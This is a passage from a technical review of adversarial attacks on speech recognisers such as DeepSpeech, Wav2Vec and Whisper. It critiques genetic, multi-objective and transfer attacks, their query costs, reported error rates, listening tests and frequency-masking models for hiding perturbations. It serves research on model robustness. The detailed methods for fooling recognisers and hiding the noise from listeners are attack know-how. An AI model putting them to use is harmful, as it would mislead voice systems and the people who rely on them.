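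Taori and colleagues argue that a near miss can still count as a success, because people and software tolerate typing errors. That is reasonable for a misspelt long word, but the opposites "on" and "off" are also only two edits apart, so the exact-match rate is the safer figure for comparing attacks.

The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals, or a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 9 dB. Taori and colleagues describe maximising this correlation as a goal, but their program never uses it. Fitness depends only on the CTC loss, and unlike Alzantot's attack, this one does not cap how much a sample can change. Only the filter and the stop at the first exact match limit the noise.

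They also expect that more generations would bring more successes but lower the correlation, and suggest that an attacker could choose where to stop. This is plausible, since mutation keeps adding noise, but they give the correlation only for the end of the test, so we don't know how much extra noise the last 13 successes required.

A more basic objection is that the attack does not fit the "black-box" setting named in the paper's title. Taori and colleagues describe an attacker who can reach a recogniser only through a service that returns text. Such an attacker could not read the character scores that their program needs or switch DeepSpeech to greedy decoding. The attack shows that exact gradients are unnecessary for some phrases, but it provides little evidence about services that return only a transcript.

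### Searching with less information

Du and colleagues' attack has the same requirement. Their gradient-free particle swarm needs a confidence value for every class, so it works on classifiers but has no direct equivalent for free text. For phrases, they use the swarm only to find a rough solution, with the CTC loss as its objective. Once the best score barely changes from one run to the next, they switch to exact gradients. The two phases resemble those of Taori's attack, but the exact gradients require access to the whole model.

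They argue that access to confidence values is realistic because many online services return them for each candidate class. In *SMACK*, however, Yu, Chang and colleagues say that transcription services usually don't provide loss values or probabilities. Both claims can be right because a classifier, unlike a transcriber, has only a short list of labels to report.

Occam, an attack from 2021, uses only the final text. It relies on co-evolution, which divides a large problem into parts, evolves each part separately and judges it in combination with the others. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, point out that Occam divides the recording into segments and assumes that these affect each other only slightly. Smaller parts are easier to search, but that assumption is harder to justify for a recurrent network like DeepSpeech's.

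Other searches were designed to make the change sound natural rather than quiet. EvolMusic used music for this, while Yu and colleagues changed the prosody of a sentence (its intonation, rhythm and loudness). Their program rebuilds the speech with a generative model, which takes the text, the original recording and a list of numbers that controls the prosody. The search changes only this list. Subtracting the original recording from the result would leave a large signal, so the usual measures of perturbation size would mean little.

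Because the attacker sees only the transcript, Yu and colleagues had to replace the CTC loss. Edit distance alone is a crude guide. Both "back" and "ok" are two edits from "book", but "back" sounds more like it and is probably easier to turn into it. They therefore also compare the sounds of the words, where replacing a sound with a similar one counts as a smaller difference. The fitness also includes a software estimate of speech quality, so their search favours natural clips, unlike Taori's.

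The search again has a genetic phase and a gradient phase, but it estimates the gradient differently. Each query changes all the numbers in the list at once in a random direction, and the program averages these directions, weighting each by its loss. The program therefore doesn't need a separate query for each number. The list should also be far shorter than the recording.

The genetic phase can also lengthen or shorten the list, and it reuses the fraction from Taori's mutation formula to decide how often. The program is meant to insert and delete numbers equally often, but the probability has no cap, and once it reaches 2, the program as printed always inserts and never deletes.

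Yu and colleagues tested 500 recordings with five target phrases each. They report exact matches for 88.3% of the attacks on DeepSpeech 2, with an average of 1,275 queries. Across five recognisers, three of them commercial, the attack averaged 84.9% exact matches and 1,157 queries. These success rates are much higher than Taori's 35%, but the two studies used different targets. Some of Yu's targets replaced only part of the original sentence, and the attack worked better when the target was similar to the original.

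Yu and colleagues also ran an older noise attack, almost certainly Taori's judging by their citation, on 100 of the same pairs. It needed 9,620 queries on average. Even a population of ten would use 30,000 queries over 3,000 generations, so these runs must have been much shorter than those in the original test. Yu and colleagues give no success rate for them, so the eightfold difference in queries is hard to interpret.

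### One noise pattern for any recording

In the maritime radio study from the last section, *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Reif, Bonasera and colleagues (2025) evolve one pattern in advance instead of running a new search for every recording. They use only the transcripts. They don't need the CTC loss because their attack is untargeted, so any extra error counts as progress.

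The pattern lasts four seconds and repeats until it covers the recording. At 16,000 samples per second it has 64,000 values, but the program evolves only 6,400 and repeats each one ten times. This makes the search smaller and puts most of the noise at low frequencies, whereas Taori's filter puts most of it at high ones. The program also sets 95% of the starting values to zero, leaving short bursts meant to resemble consonants such as p, t and k, which recognisers often get wrong.

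Fitness is the character error rate, summed over a set of training clips, minus a penalty for noise above a chosen threshold. The threshold is a share of the recording's average energy, measured in the bands of the mel scale. The main tests evolved a population of 100 candidates for 30 generations on ten clips. These settings imply up to 30,000 queries to evolve the pattern, which can then be applied to new speech without further queries.

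Reif and colleagues tested the patterns on Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that takes raw audio as input, with clips from a collection of audiobook recordings:

| Noise threshold | Mean character error rate | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.3 | 19.7% | 31.2% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 53.2% | 66.7% |

Random noise of the kind that the search starts with barely raised the error rates, so evolution did make the perturbations more effective. But the successful patterns are loud, and Reif and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is clearly audible. If the threshold measures power, 0.5 corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 3 dB. In a listening test, 19 people still transcribed the clips with far fewer errors than Wav2Vec, and most said they could follow the speech.

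A pattern evolved on a single clip also worked on other clips, with an average word error rate of 39.5%. The rate was 50.5% with ten training clips, 36.5% with 20 and 45.0% with 100, so adding more clips did not reliably help. Reif and colleagues emphasise that a pattern from one clip can cause errors in more than 20% of the words in over 90% of recordings. This was the best result from repeated runs, so the average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

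Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, was more resistant to noise, and it did not always give the same transcript for the same recording. An unchanged candidate could therefore score well in one generation and badly in the next. Reif and colleagues found that patterns evolved on Wav2Vec caused more errors in Whisper, on average, than patterns evolved on Whisper itself, although the most damaging single pattern was evolved on Whisper. This suggests that evolving patterns on a model that gives steady feedback can be more useful than evolving them on the target model.

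### Evolution against Whisper in 2026

In July 2026, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested a genetic search on Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. They fixed its settings so that the same audio should always give the same transcript. Their program, GATAS, reads only the transcript and looks for any change in meaning. It is meant to find faults in recognisers, but it works as an untargeted attack.

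GATAS changes synthetic speech. A text-to-speech model represents each phoneme, or unit of sound, as a list of 512 numbers. GATAS mixes each list with random numbers, in proportions set by a weight between 0 and 1. It evolves only these weights, one per phoneme, so a sentence of 30 phonemes has 30 values to search. Because the text-to-speech model then turns the mixtures into audio, the result tends to sound natural.

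The search has two separate objectives, which are to reduce the share of the original content words that remain in the transcript and to keep the new clip sounding similar to the unaltered one, as estimated automatically. A run stops early when at most half of the content words remain and the sound is still good enough. Otherwise it continues for 100 generations of 100 candidates, for a total of 10,000 queries.

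Wilbrand Peña and colleagues compared four methods on 100 sentences. The second used the same search but mixed the finished speech with random noise. The third was SMACK, adapted to look for any wrong transcript. The fourth was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows exact gradients and keeps the perturbation within a fixed limit. Ten people rated the sound quality of ten clips from each method on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the unaltered synthetic speech 4.92.

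| Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Character-level change | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATAS | 98% | 5,067 | 0.05 | 4.81 |
| Same search on the waveform | 99% | 7,039 | 0.70 | 1.24 |
| SMACK, adapted | 100% | 300 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| PGD, with gradients | 100% | 200 | 0.16 | 3.73 |

The success rates are less informative than the query counts because any difference in the transcript, even one letter, counts as a success. GATAS averaged 5,067 queries, so up to half of its runs could have used the whole budget without meeting both conditions for an early stop. For the search on the waveform, up to 70% of runs could have done so.

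The first two rows make the most useful comparison, since they use the same algorithm and limit and differ only in what the search changes. Changing phonemes kept the speech clean, while mixing in noise ruined it. However, GATAS changed far less of the transcript. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want plausible mistakes, but an attacker who wants to disrupt a transcript would see it as a weakness.

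It is also unclear how many of these changes are the recogniser's mistakes. In one example, "hikes" became "Heiks" after GATAS had altered that part of the sentence. If the altered word sounds like "Heiks", Whisper transcribed it correctly. Having listeners write down the words they heard would have settled this, but they instead rated how coherent each clip was, with GATAS scoring 3.86 and unaltered speech 4.01.

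SMACK's rating of 1.31 is much lower than in its own paper, where 168 people rated four of its clips at 3.58 on average and the originals at 3.77. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues explain that the method depends on having a target, which they had removed. They also gave it 300 queries per sentence, about a quarter of what it originally used. Because they tested an adapted version, their result is weak evidence about SMACK itself.

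An attacker could also avoid querying Whisper by preparing the perturbation on another model. In June 2026, Xie, Cullen and colleagues tested this in *Hearing the Unspoken* with four kinds of untargeted attack. Three used neural networks trained to generate perturbations, and the fourth used one fixed perturbation for all recordings. The researchers built the attacks on Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, two models trained with the CTC loss, and kept the signal-to-noise ratio at 20 dB.

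The attacks transferred between Wav2Vec and HuBERT. Perturbations built on Wav2Vec raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper small, where the four attacks gave average word error rates between 4.37% and 4.58%, compared with about 4% on clean speech.

Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's design. Whisper writes text one piece at a time and can use the words it has already produced to override a damaged stretch of sound. It also processes up to 30 seconds of audio together, while the perturbation covered only three seconds. All four attacks failed in the same way, which suggests that the cause is Whisper rather than one poor attack, but the experiment did not test these explanations separately.

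This seems to contradict Reif and colleagues, whose Wav2Vec patterns did transfer to Whisper. The most likely reason is a difference in loudness. At 20 dB, the noise has 1% of the energy of the speech it covers. A threshold of 0.5 allows about 50%, and the pattern runs through the whole recording. The two groups also used different sizes of Whisper, and neither tried the other's noise level.

Whisper's resistance to perturbations made for other models does not protect it from an attacker who has the model itself, which anyone can download. In the July test, PGD with exact gradients changed Whisper tiny's transcript for all 100 sentences, taking about 16 seconds per sentence.

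## Treating quietness and attack success as separate objectives

The attacks described so far handle quietness in one of two ways. Carlini and Wagner add the size of the perturbation to their loss, with a weight that sets how much it counts. Alzantot's and Taori's genetic algorithms leave it out of the fitness score. A third way is to give each candidate one score for quietness and another for how close its transcript is to the target, and to keep the two separate. One candidate may be quieter while another is closer to the target, so the program needs a rule for ranking pairs of scores.

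### Dominance and the Pareto front

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Suppose a program has four candidates, and lower scores are better for both distortion and text error:

| Candidate | Distortion | Text error | Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.25 | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 0.75 |
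|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

B dominates C because it is lower on both scores. Nothing dominates A, B or D, so these three form the front.

The weighted sum in the table is $w \cdot \text{distortion} + (1-w) \cdot \text{text error}$, which is $6-4w$ for A, 4.5 for B and $2+4w$ for D. B therefore beats A only if $w$ is below 0.375, and beats D only if $w$ is above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, so a search that minimises the sum will never return B, although no other candidate dominates it. On a plot of the two scores, the straight line from A to D passes through (4, 4), and B lies on the far side of that line from zero. Minimising a weighted sum misses any candidate that, like B, lies between two others but beyond the line joining them.

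Minimising the sum for many different weights is nevertheless a standard way to map a front. Das and Dennis examined the method's limits in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997). Other ways of reducing two scores to one can do better. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) compares weighted sums with three alternatives and notes that the choice affects whether a search can reach these parts of the front. Setting a limit on distortion also works. If the program minimises text error while keeping distortion to at most 5, it finds B. Carlini and Wagner's bound on the peak can therefore reach compromises that their weight $c$ alone would miss.

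Weights also have a practical drawback, because each new weight needs a new run. For example, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), which attacks Whisper small by altering speech features and rebuilding the audio from them, maps its trade-off by varying a perceptual weight and a limit on the feature change. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), a larger weight on quietness made the perturbation less noticeable, but the number of iterations grew exponentially, and the result was still audible as noise when the researcher ran out of computing power.

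How useful B is depends on the attack. An attacker who needs an exact phrase can't use a recording that only partly matches it, however quiet, so the only useful result on the front is the quietest candidate with a text error of zero. B may still help during the search as a parent of better candidates. In an untargeted attack, where more errors are better but a few may be enough, the intermediate candidates are useful results in themselves.

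### Keeping the candidates spread out

A genetic algorithm can look for the whole front in one run because it works with a population. The best-known method is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). In each generation it pools the parents with their children and finds every candidate that no other candidate dominates. These form the first front. It sets them aside and repeats the process on the rest until the whole pool is sorted into fronts, then fills the next generation one front at a time, in order.

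Parents compete directly with their children, so a candidate on the first front survives unless that front alone is too large for the population. The two genetic attacks in the previous sections lack this protection, so they can lose their best candidate from one generation to the next.

Usually the last front to be admitted doesn't fit completely. NSGA-II then keeps the candidates with the most space around them, which it measures by the crowding distance. For each objective $m$, the program sorts the front by that score and takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours as a share of the full range:

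$$d_i = \sum_m \frac{f_m(i+1) - f_m(i-1)}{f_m^{\max} - f_m^{\min}}$$

The candidates at either end get an infinite crowding distance, so they always stay. If a candidate E is added at (4.6, 4.4), very close to B, then B has a crowding distance of 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05 and E has 0.375 + 0.625 = 1.00. If there is room for only three, the program keeps A, B and D and drops E.

A small crowding distance means that a candidate has many close neighbours. Khare and colleagues, who brought this method to speech recognition in 2018, define it the opposite way, giving high values to candidates with many neighbours. Combining their definition with the usual rule of keeping high values would fill the population with near-duplicates. Their definition of dominance also omits the condition that a candidate must be better on at least one objective, so two identical candidates would dominate each other. These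 errors may be only in the written description, and the program could still have ranked the candidates correctly.

### Two scores for a recording

Khare and colleagues measure the change in sound as the Euclidean distance between the MFCCs of the original and altered recordings. They compare transcripts by edit distance. The goal of an untargeted attack is to increase the edit distance from the recogniser's original transcript, while the goal of a targeted attack is to reduce the distance from the target transcript.

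Neither score requires anything from the recogniser except its transcript, so the attack is strictly black-box, whereas Taori's needs the CTC loss. However, edit distance guides the search much more coarsely than the CTC loss does, because it is a whole number and most small changes to the audio don't affect it.

Measuring attack success by edit distance also limits how many candidates the Pareto front can hold. Among candidates with the same edit distance, the one with the smallest MFCC distance dominates the others, so the front has at most one candidate per edit distance, apart from exact ties. If the first 100 candidates of a targeted attack produce edit distances of 18, 19 and 20, at most three of them are on the front. The MFCC distance still separates the remaining candidates, but only by how much they changed the features. The CTC loss would show which had come closest to the target.

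The program creates 100 candidates by adding uniform random noise to the original, and keeps the best 30 after each generation. It stops after 50 generations, or earlier if the front doesn't change for two generations in a row. Khare and colleagues don't report the number of queries. If each surviving candidate is the first parent in one pair on average, and each pair has three children, the attack makes about 5,000 queries. Taori's attack would need 300,000 with a population of 100.

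They compared NSGA-II with a simpler multi-objective genetic algorithm (MOGA), which uses three schemes to pair parents. Roulette-wheel selection gives fitter candidates better odds of being chosen, but the paper doesn't explain how they combined the two scores into the single fitness value this requires. The other two schemes rank the population once by sound and once by text. Same-rank selection pairs the candidates ranked first on each list, then those ranked second, and so on. Inverse-rank selection reverses one list before pairing, which is supposed to maintain diversity.

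On a front with two objectives, however, inverse-rank selection pairs every candidate with itself. A, B and D rank in that order for sound and in the order D, B, A for text. Reversing the second list gives A, B, D again, so crossover produces copies. The scheme can mix different candidates only when some of them lie behind the front.

### Why averaging makes the noise quieter

The genetic algorithms in the previous sections make a child by taking some samples from each parent. Khare and colleagues instead average the parents' whole recordings, once in equal parts and twice in a ratio of two to one. They call this single-point crossover, although that term normally means cutting both parents at one point and joining the pieces.

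Averaging leaves the speech unchanged, because both parents contain the same speech. The child's perturbation is $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$, and its energy is

$$\left\| \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} \right\|_2^2 = \frac{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2}{4} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_{1,i}\,\delta_{2,i}$$

If the two perturbations are independent noise, the last sum is close to zero. If each also has energy $E$, averaging them gives a child with energy $E/2$, a reduction of 3 dB. Mixing them in a ratio of two to one gives $5E/9$, a reduction of 2.6 dB. A child that takes half of its samples from each parent has an energy of about $E$, so it is no quieter than its parents.

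Averaging the parents' perturbations gives this attack a way to reduce noise that Alzantot's and Taori's attacks lack. The parts that both parents share stay at full strength, while the parts that differ shrink. If the shared part fools the recogniser, the child keeps it and loses some of the other noise. But if the parents fool the recogniser in different ways, each pattern drops to half its amplitude and both may stop working.

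The effect fades as the candidates become related. Even an equal mixture of all 100 starting perturbations would be only 20 dB quieter than one of them, and in practice the population will lose most of those 100 lines of descent early on. Mutation also adds new noise by changing each sample with a probability of 0.005, which averages 160 samples in a two-second clip. Isolated changes like these can sound like small clicks, and some of the 27 people in the group's listening test reported hearing ticks.

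### What MFCC distance measures

MFCCs match hearing better than a plain sum of squared sample changes does. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording $x$ amounts to adding the perturbation $-2x$, which has four times the energy of the speech, so the signal-to-noise ratio is −6 dB. Yet the recording sounds the same, and its MFCCs are identical because they depend only on the energy at each frequency.

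Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) mainly serve to describe speech to a recogniser, and they leave out much of what a listener hears. Recognisers typically keep only the first dozen or so coefficients, which capture the broad shape of the spectrum but little of the fine structure that carries the pitch of a voice. A pitch change that is obvious to a listener can therefore alter the MFCCs relatively little.

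For DeepSpeech, the sound objective compares features close to the network's own input. Khare and colleagues computed their MFCCs over 25-millisecond slices every 10 milliseconds, while DeepSpeech uses 32-millisecond slices every 20 milliseconds, so the two sets of features are similar but not the same. Together, the sound and text objectives therefore favour small changes to the network's input that cause large changes in its transcript. This is a sensible way to find the inputs to which the network is most sensitive, but it does little to remove noise that a person can hear and that barely changes the MFCCs.

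The correlation between the two waveforms is a partial check on loudness, since the search did not optimise it. It averaged 0.97 to 0.98, which corresponds to noise at 20% to 25% of the speech's amplitude. By this measure, the perturbations are probably far louder than Carlini and Wagner's.

### The results, and a rate that is not a rate

Khare and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech and a model built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit for speech recognition, using 100 Common Voice recordings. They report these mean word error rates:

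| Attack | Recogniser | Unaltered recordings | MOGA | NSGA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (higher is better for the attacker) | DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Untargeted | Kaldi | 1.0 | 3.9 | 4.68 |
| Targeted (lower is better for the attacker) | DeepSpeech | – | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| Targeted | Kaldi | – | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The abstract reports an increase in word error rate of up to 980%, which is the rise from 0.5 to 5.4. If these figures were really rates, then before the attack DeepSpeech would have got half of the words wrong and Kaldi would have made as many errors as there were words. After the attack, DeepSpeech would have made more than five errors per spoken word, which would mean adding many words that nobody said.

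The printed examples do not match that. In one, the transcript changed from "the one you are blocking" to "the money of locking", which is four errors in five words (80%). The other two untargeted examples have two errors in four words (50%) and five in five (100%). The three examples average 3.7 errors per recording, so the figures in the table appear to be errors per recording, not percentages. Khare and colleagues also say that the "WER" between an original text and its target is roughly the number of words in the original, about five or six, which only makes sense for a count.

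On this reading, and with about five words per recording, DeepSpeech's word error rate rose from roughly 10% to just over 100%, which makes the attack severe. The 980% is correct as a relative increase, but it is so large mainly because DeepSpeech made few errors to begin with. It is also the result for MOGA, the better of the two selection schemes on DeepSpeech; NSGA-II raised errors there by 640%. The 368% for Kaldi is likewise the better result, but it comes from NSGA-II. Because each scheme did better on one recogniser, the untargeted results give no reason to prefer either.

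Random noise at the same level would also have caused errors, but Khare and colleagues do not report how many. DeepSpeech averaged 3.6 errors on recordings made to fool Kaldi, almost as many as the 3.7 on recordings that NSGA-II had evolved against DeepSpeech itself. Either the two recognisers share weaknesses, or DeepSpeech makes many errors with any noise this loud. Recordings made to fool DeepSpeech had a much smaller effect on Kaldi, which averaged 1.9 errors on them compared with 1.0 on unaltered speech.

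For the targeted attacks, the text says the transcripts were on average 1.0 words from the target for DeepSpeech and 1.83 for Kaldi, but the best figures in the table are 1.5 and 3.33. Subtracting the errors on unaltered recordings would explain the first difference but not the second. Each target had at least two words and at most one more than the original, so a typical target had perhaps four. An average of 1.5 errors is clearly better than the four an empty transcript would have. One of the group's three examples matches its target exactly, but the group doesn't report how many transcripts did overall, so there is no figure to compare with the 35% exact matches in Taori's test.

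When Khare and colleagues reran Taori's attack, it hardly changed the transcripts, averaging 5.0 errors with a correlation of 0.99. They conclude that their own method gets much closer to the target at comparable similarity. However, the comparison is weak evidence for using two objectives. They do not say how many generations they allowed Taori's attack, which originally ran for up to 3,000, and many of their targets were longer than the two-word targets it was originally tested on. The two programs also differ in crossover, mutation and starting noise. The paper does not test the same genetic algorithm with the two scores added together, which would be necessary to isolate the benefit of a front.

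### Choosing from the front

When the search ends, Khare and colleagues may have several candidates that do not dominate each other, and they pick one at random. In the example with A, B and D, the text error of the result could be 6, 4.5 or 2. In a targeted attack, the front can even include a nearly unaltered recording whose transcript has not changed. A random choice ignores the trade-off that the search has found. Taking the candidate with the lowest edit distance would need no further queries and could only improve the text scores, though with more noise.

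Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, in their 2026 search against Whisper tiny, keep an archive of every undominated candidate from all generations and choose from it by a fixed rule that favours a balance between the scores. Judging by its name, this step appears to scale each score by its threshold and add up the cubes, which penalises a candidate for being very bad on one score. The cubes add up to 182 for B (4.5 and 4.5) and 224 for both A and D, so this rule picks B, which a plain sum would never pick.

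Their results also show that the quality of a front is limited by the kinds of changes the search can make. When the program mixed noise into the waveform, few additional runs met both thresholds after about 20 generations. They argue that the two objectives conflict in the waveform, because changing the words there means damaging the signal, and that altering phonemes largely removes the conflict. The same algorithm met the thresholds more often and sooner when it varied phonemes, which supports their argument.

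Some multi-objective attacks do not include quietness as an objective. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a multi-objective attack on Whisper that aims to reduce both its accuracy and its efficiency.

### A third objective for bad timing

The attacks described so far align the perturbation with the speech to the exact sample. If someone played the noise from a separate loudspeaker while another person spoke, it would start too early or too late. Ishida and Ono therefore used a Pareto front to look for noise that makes a single-word classifier fail regardless of when the noise starts.

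Their program plays each candidate at nine time shifts of up to half a second in either direction, and minimises three scores:

- the classifier's mean confidence in the correct word over the nine shifts
- the standard deviation of that confidence
- the distance between the MFCCs of the original and altered clips, with the noise in its intended position

The mean confidence can hide a failure at one shift. If the confidence is 0.2 at eight shifts and 0.9 at the ninth, the mean is 0.28, but the classifier still recognises the word at the ninth. A candidate with a confidence of 0.28 at all nine shifts has the same mean and probably succeeds at every shift. The second score, the standard deviation, distinguishes the two candidates because it is 0.22 for the first and 0 for the second. Ishida and Ono considered using the worst of the nine values instead, but rejected it because it would not reflect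 small improvements at the other shifts.

A low standard deviation in confidence across shifts is not useful by itself. The unaltered clip has the same confidence at every shift and no distortion, so it is perfect on two of the three scores. It therefore belongs on the Pareto front, even though it fails on the first score.

The program searches with MOEA/D, a method that divides the problem into many single-objective problems, each with its own weights $\lambda_i$. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that researchers often recommend this family of methods when there are many objectives. Ishida and Ono's version doesn't add the weighted scores. It minimises the largest of them, measured from the best value $z_i^*$ found so far on each objective:

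$$g(x) = \max_i \; \lambda_i \, \left| f_i(x) - z_i^* \right|$$

In the earlier example, the best value on each objective is 2. With both weights at 0.5, A and D score 2 and B scores 1.25, so B wins with the lowest score. The method still uses weights, but taking the maximum lets it find solutions in dents in the trade-off curve that a sum misses.

Ishida and Ono ran a population of 100 for 2,000 generations. If the program tests 100 new candidates per generation at nine shifts each, one attack takes 1.8 million queries. The search starts from random values over the whole permitted range, so the early perturbations were large.

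Noise from Alzantot's attack, used for comparison, worked when it lined up with the speech but quickly lost its effect with even a small shift. This is unsurprising, since Alzantot's program tests only one position. For six of the ten words, the new noise kept the confidence in the correct word below 0.49 at every shift within half a second. Because the clips last one second, noise that works over this range also works at any time if it repeats continuously.

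The count of six is approximate because the threshold of 0.49 is the average confidence of the strongest wrong word. If that word had only 0.40 in a particular clip, the classifier would still be right with a confidence of 0.45 in the correct word. For "left", the noise failed at shifts of −0.25 to −0.15 seconds and 0.25 to 0.35 seconds. If the nine test positions were evenly spaced, they would be 0.125 seconds apart, and both failure ranges would fit into gaps between them. But the paper's formula describes the shifts as random, so this may be a coincidence.

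### The price of tolerating bad timing

One would expect noise that works at every shift to be louder than noise that has to work at only one. The three-objective front could be used to test this, but Ishida and Ono plot the size of the perturbation only for a "down" clip, to show how the search progressed. They chose an example for each word from plots of just the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, apparently without considering distortion. They give no loudness figures for their noise or for Alzantot's.

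Two candidates on the front for the word "down" have the same mean confidence but different standard deviations. The steadier one fooled the classifier at every shift, while the other sometimes failed when the noise came 0.2 to 0.4 seconds late. If the steadier candidate also had the lower MFCC distance, it would dominate the other, which could then not be on the front. So in this case, greater tolerance to timing must have come with more distortion. The plots don't show whether the difference was large enough to hear.

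One could measure how much louder a perturbation must be to work at all nine shifts by comparing the size of the quietest candidate that does so with that of the quietest that works at zero shift. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) makes a similar comparison for images. It first compares the success rates of four attacks under the same limit on the size of the change. Then it sets each attack's limit so that the attack succeeds about half the time, and compares how the altered images look.

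## What listeners hear

Programs use peak levels, signal-to-noise ratios and MFCC distances to approximate human hearing. Several groups also played their altered clips to people, but the results are hard to compare because some groups asked whether listeners still understood the words, some whether they heard any noise, and some whether they could tell the altered clip from the original.

A clear voice over a loud hiss passes a test of whether listeners understand the words, but fails tests of whether the clip sounds clean on its own and whether it sounds the same as the original. A clip with a very faint hiss may seem clean on its own yet stand out when played next to the original. Which test matters depends on the attack. A person who overhears an altered recording usually doesn't have the original to compare it with, but an investigator may have both files.

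### Do people still understand the words?

Alzantot and colleagues tested only what listeners understood. They asked 23 people to label clips that had fooled the word spotter, without telling them the original or target word, and collected 1,500 labels. People chose the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's target 0.6% of the time (about nine labels) and some other word 9.4% of the time.

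The other 9.4% is harder to interpret, because the group reports no labels for unaltered clips. People probably mishear some one-second recordings even without added noise. The test also didn't measure how noisy the clips sounded.

Khare and colleagues had 27 people transcribe altered sentences. The listeners' average "word error rate" was 1.5, which is again most likely a count of errors per recording. They apparently transcribed only altered clips, and they made more errors than the 0.5 that DeepSpeech averaged on the originals, so the result doesn't support the group's conclusion that people found no significant difference between the altered clips and the originals. But people did transcribe the clips much more accurately than the attacked recognisers, which averaged 3.7 to 5.4 errors in the untargeted attacks. Over 80% of the listeners needed little or no effort to understand the clips.

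*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) has the clearest result on whether listeners can understand attacked speech. Each of 25 listeners transcribed one version of a clip, either the original or the output of one of four attacks, and every transcript was correct. The noisiest attack had an average SNR of 3.6 dB, so the noise had 44% of the energy of the speech.

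Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked listeners to write down any words they heard in the background. Three people noticed some, and one of them correctly identified "please" from the target phrase "Please open the door". Attackers can therefore add a lot of noise before people stop understanding the speech, and the target phrase is rarely audible.

### Do people hear noise?

Khare's listeners also judged whether the altered clips sounded natural. Most (73%) said they did, while 27% heard ticks that made them suspect synthetic audio. When asked to tell originals from altered clips, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is surprising because the noise had 20% to 25% of the speech's amplitude. The paper doesn't say whether people could play the two versions side by side. If they couldn't, they may have taken the added noise for the ordinary background noise of an amateur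 recording.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, with unaltered clips as a control. They recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to wear headphones. They dropped three who got questions with obvious answers wrong. Some participants heard one clip at a time and reported whether it had any background noise.

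Listeners heard noise in 66% of the clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and in 19% of the unaltered clips. People therefore sometimes report noise when nobody has added any, but the higher rate for the attack clips shows that the perturbations, though small, are often audible. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the attack paper and the paper reporting this listening test, so the result doesn't come from a rival group.

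With a new attack that hides the perturbation under the sounds of the recording itself, the share fell to 23%.

### How one sound hides another

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. Audio compression formats use it to discard detail that nobody would hear. The masking threshold is the level, at each frequency and moment, below which a listener cannot hear sound added to the recording.

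Qin and colleagues calculate the threshold for overlapping slices of 2,048 samples:

1. The program measures the level at each frequency and scales the levels so that the loudest component counts as 96 dB.
2. It looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence. Within half a Bark of each other, it keeps only the strongest. The Bark scale, like the mel scale, follows human hearing, and it divides the main range into 24 bands.
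3. For each masker, it calculates how much sound the masker hides at its own frequency and at the frequencies around it.
4. It adds up the energies of these individual thresholds and of the threshold in quiet, the level of the faintest sound that people can hear at each frequency.

In step 3, let a masker have level $P$ and Bark position $b$. At its own frequency it hides sounds up to

$$P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b$$

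decibels. Towards lower frequencies, this limit falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher frequencies it falls more slowly when the masker is loud, by $27 - 0.37\,(P-40)$ dB per Bark for any $P$ above 40. For a single tone at 1,000 Hz, which is about 8.5 on the Bark scale, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Frequency of the added sound | Threshold next to an 80 dB tone | Threshold next to a 40 dB tone |
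|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 45 dB | 7 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 72 dB | 32 dB |
| 1,165 Hz | 59 dB | 7 dB |
| 1,355 Hz | 47 dB | 2 dB |

Loud speech can hide a large perturbation, mostly at and just above the frequencies where the voice is strongest. An attacker can hide almost nothing in a pause, because listeners can hear any sound above the threshold in quiet.

The model treats every masker as a pure tone, so it underestimates how much noise-like sounds such as "s" can hide. But the 96 dB is a guess, because the attacker does not know how loudly someone will play the clip. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, call this kind of scaling only an approximation. When the clip is played more quietly, faint noise falls below the threshold in quiet, but masking also spreads less far, as the right-hand column shows.

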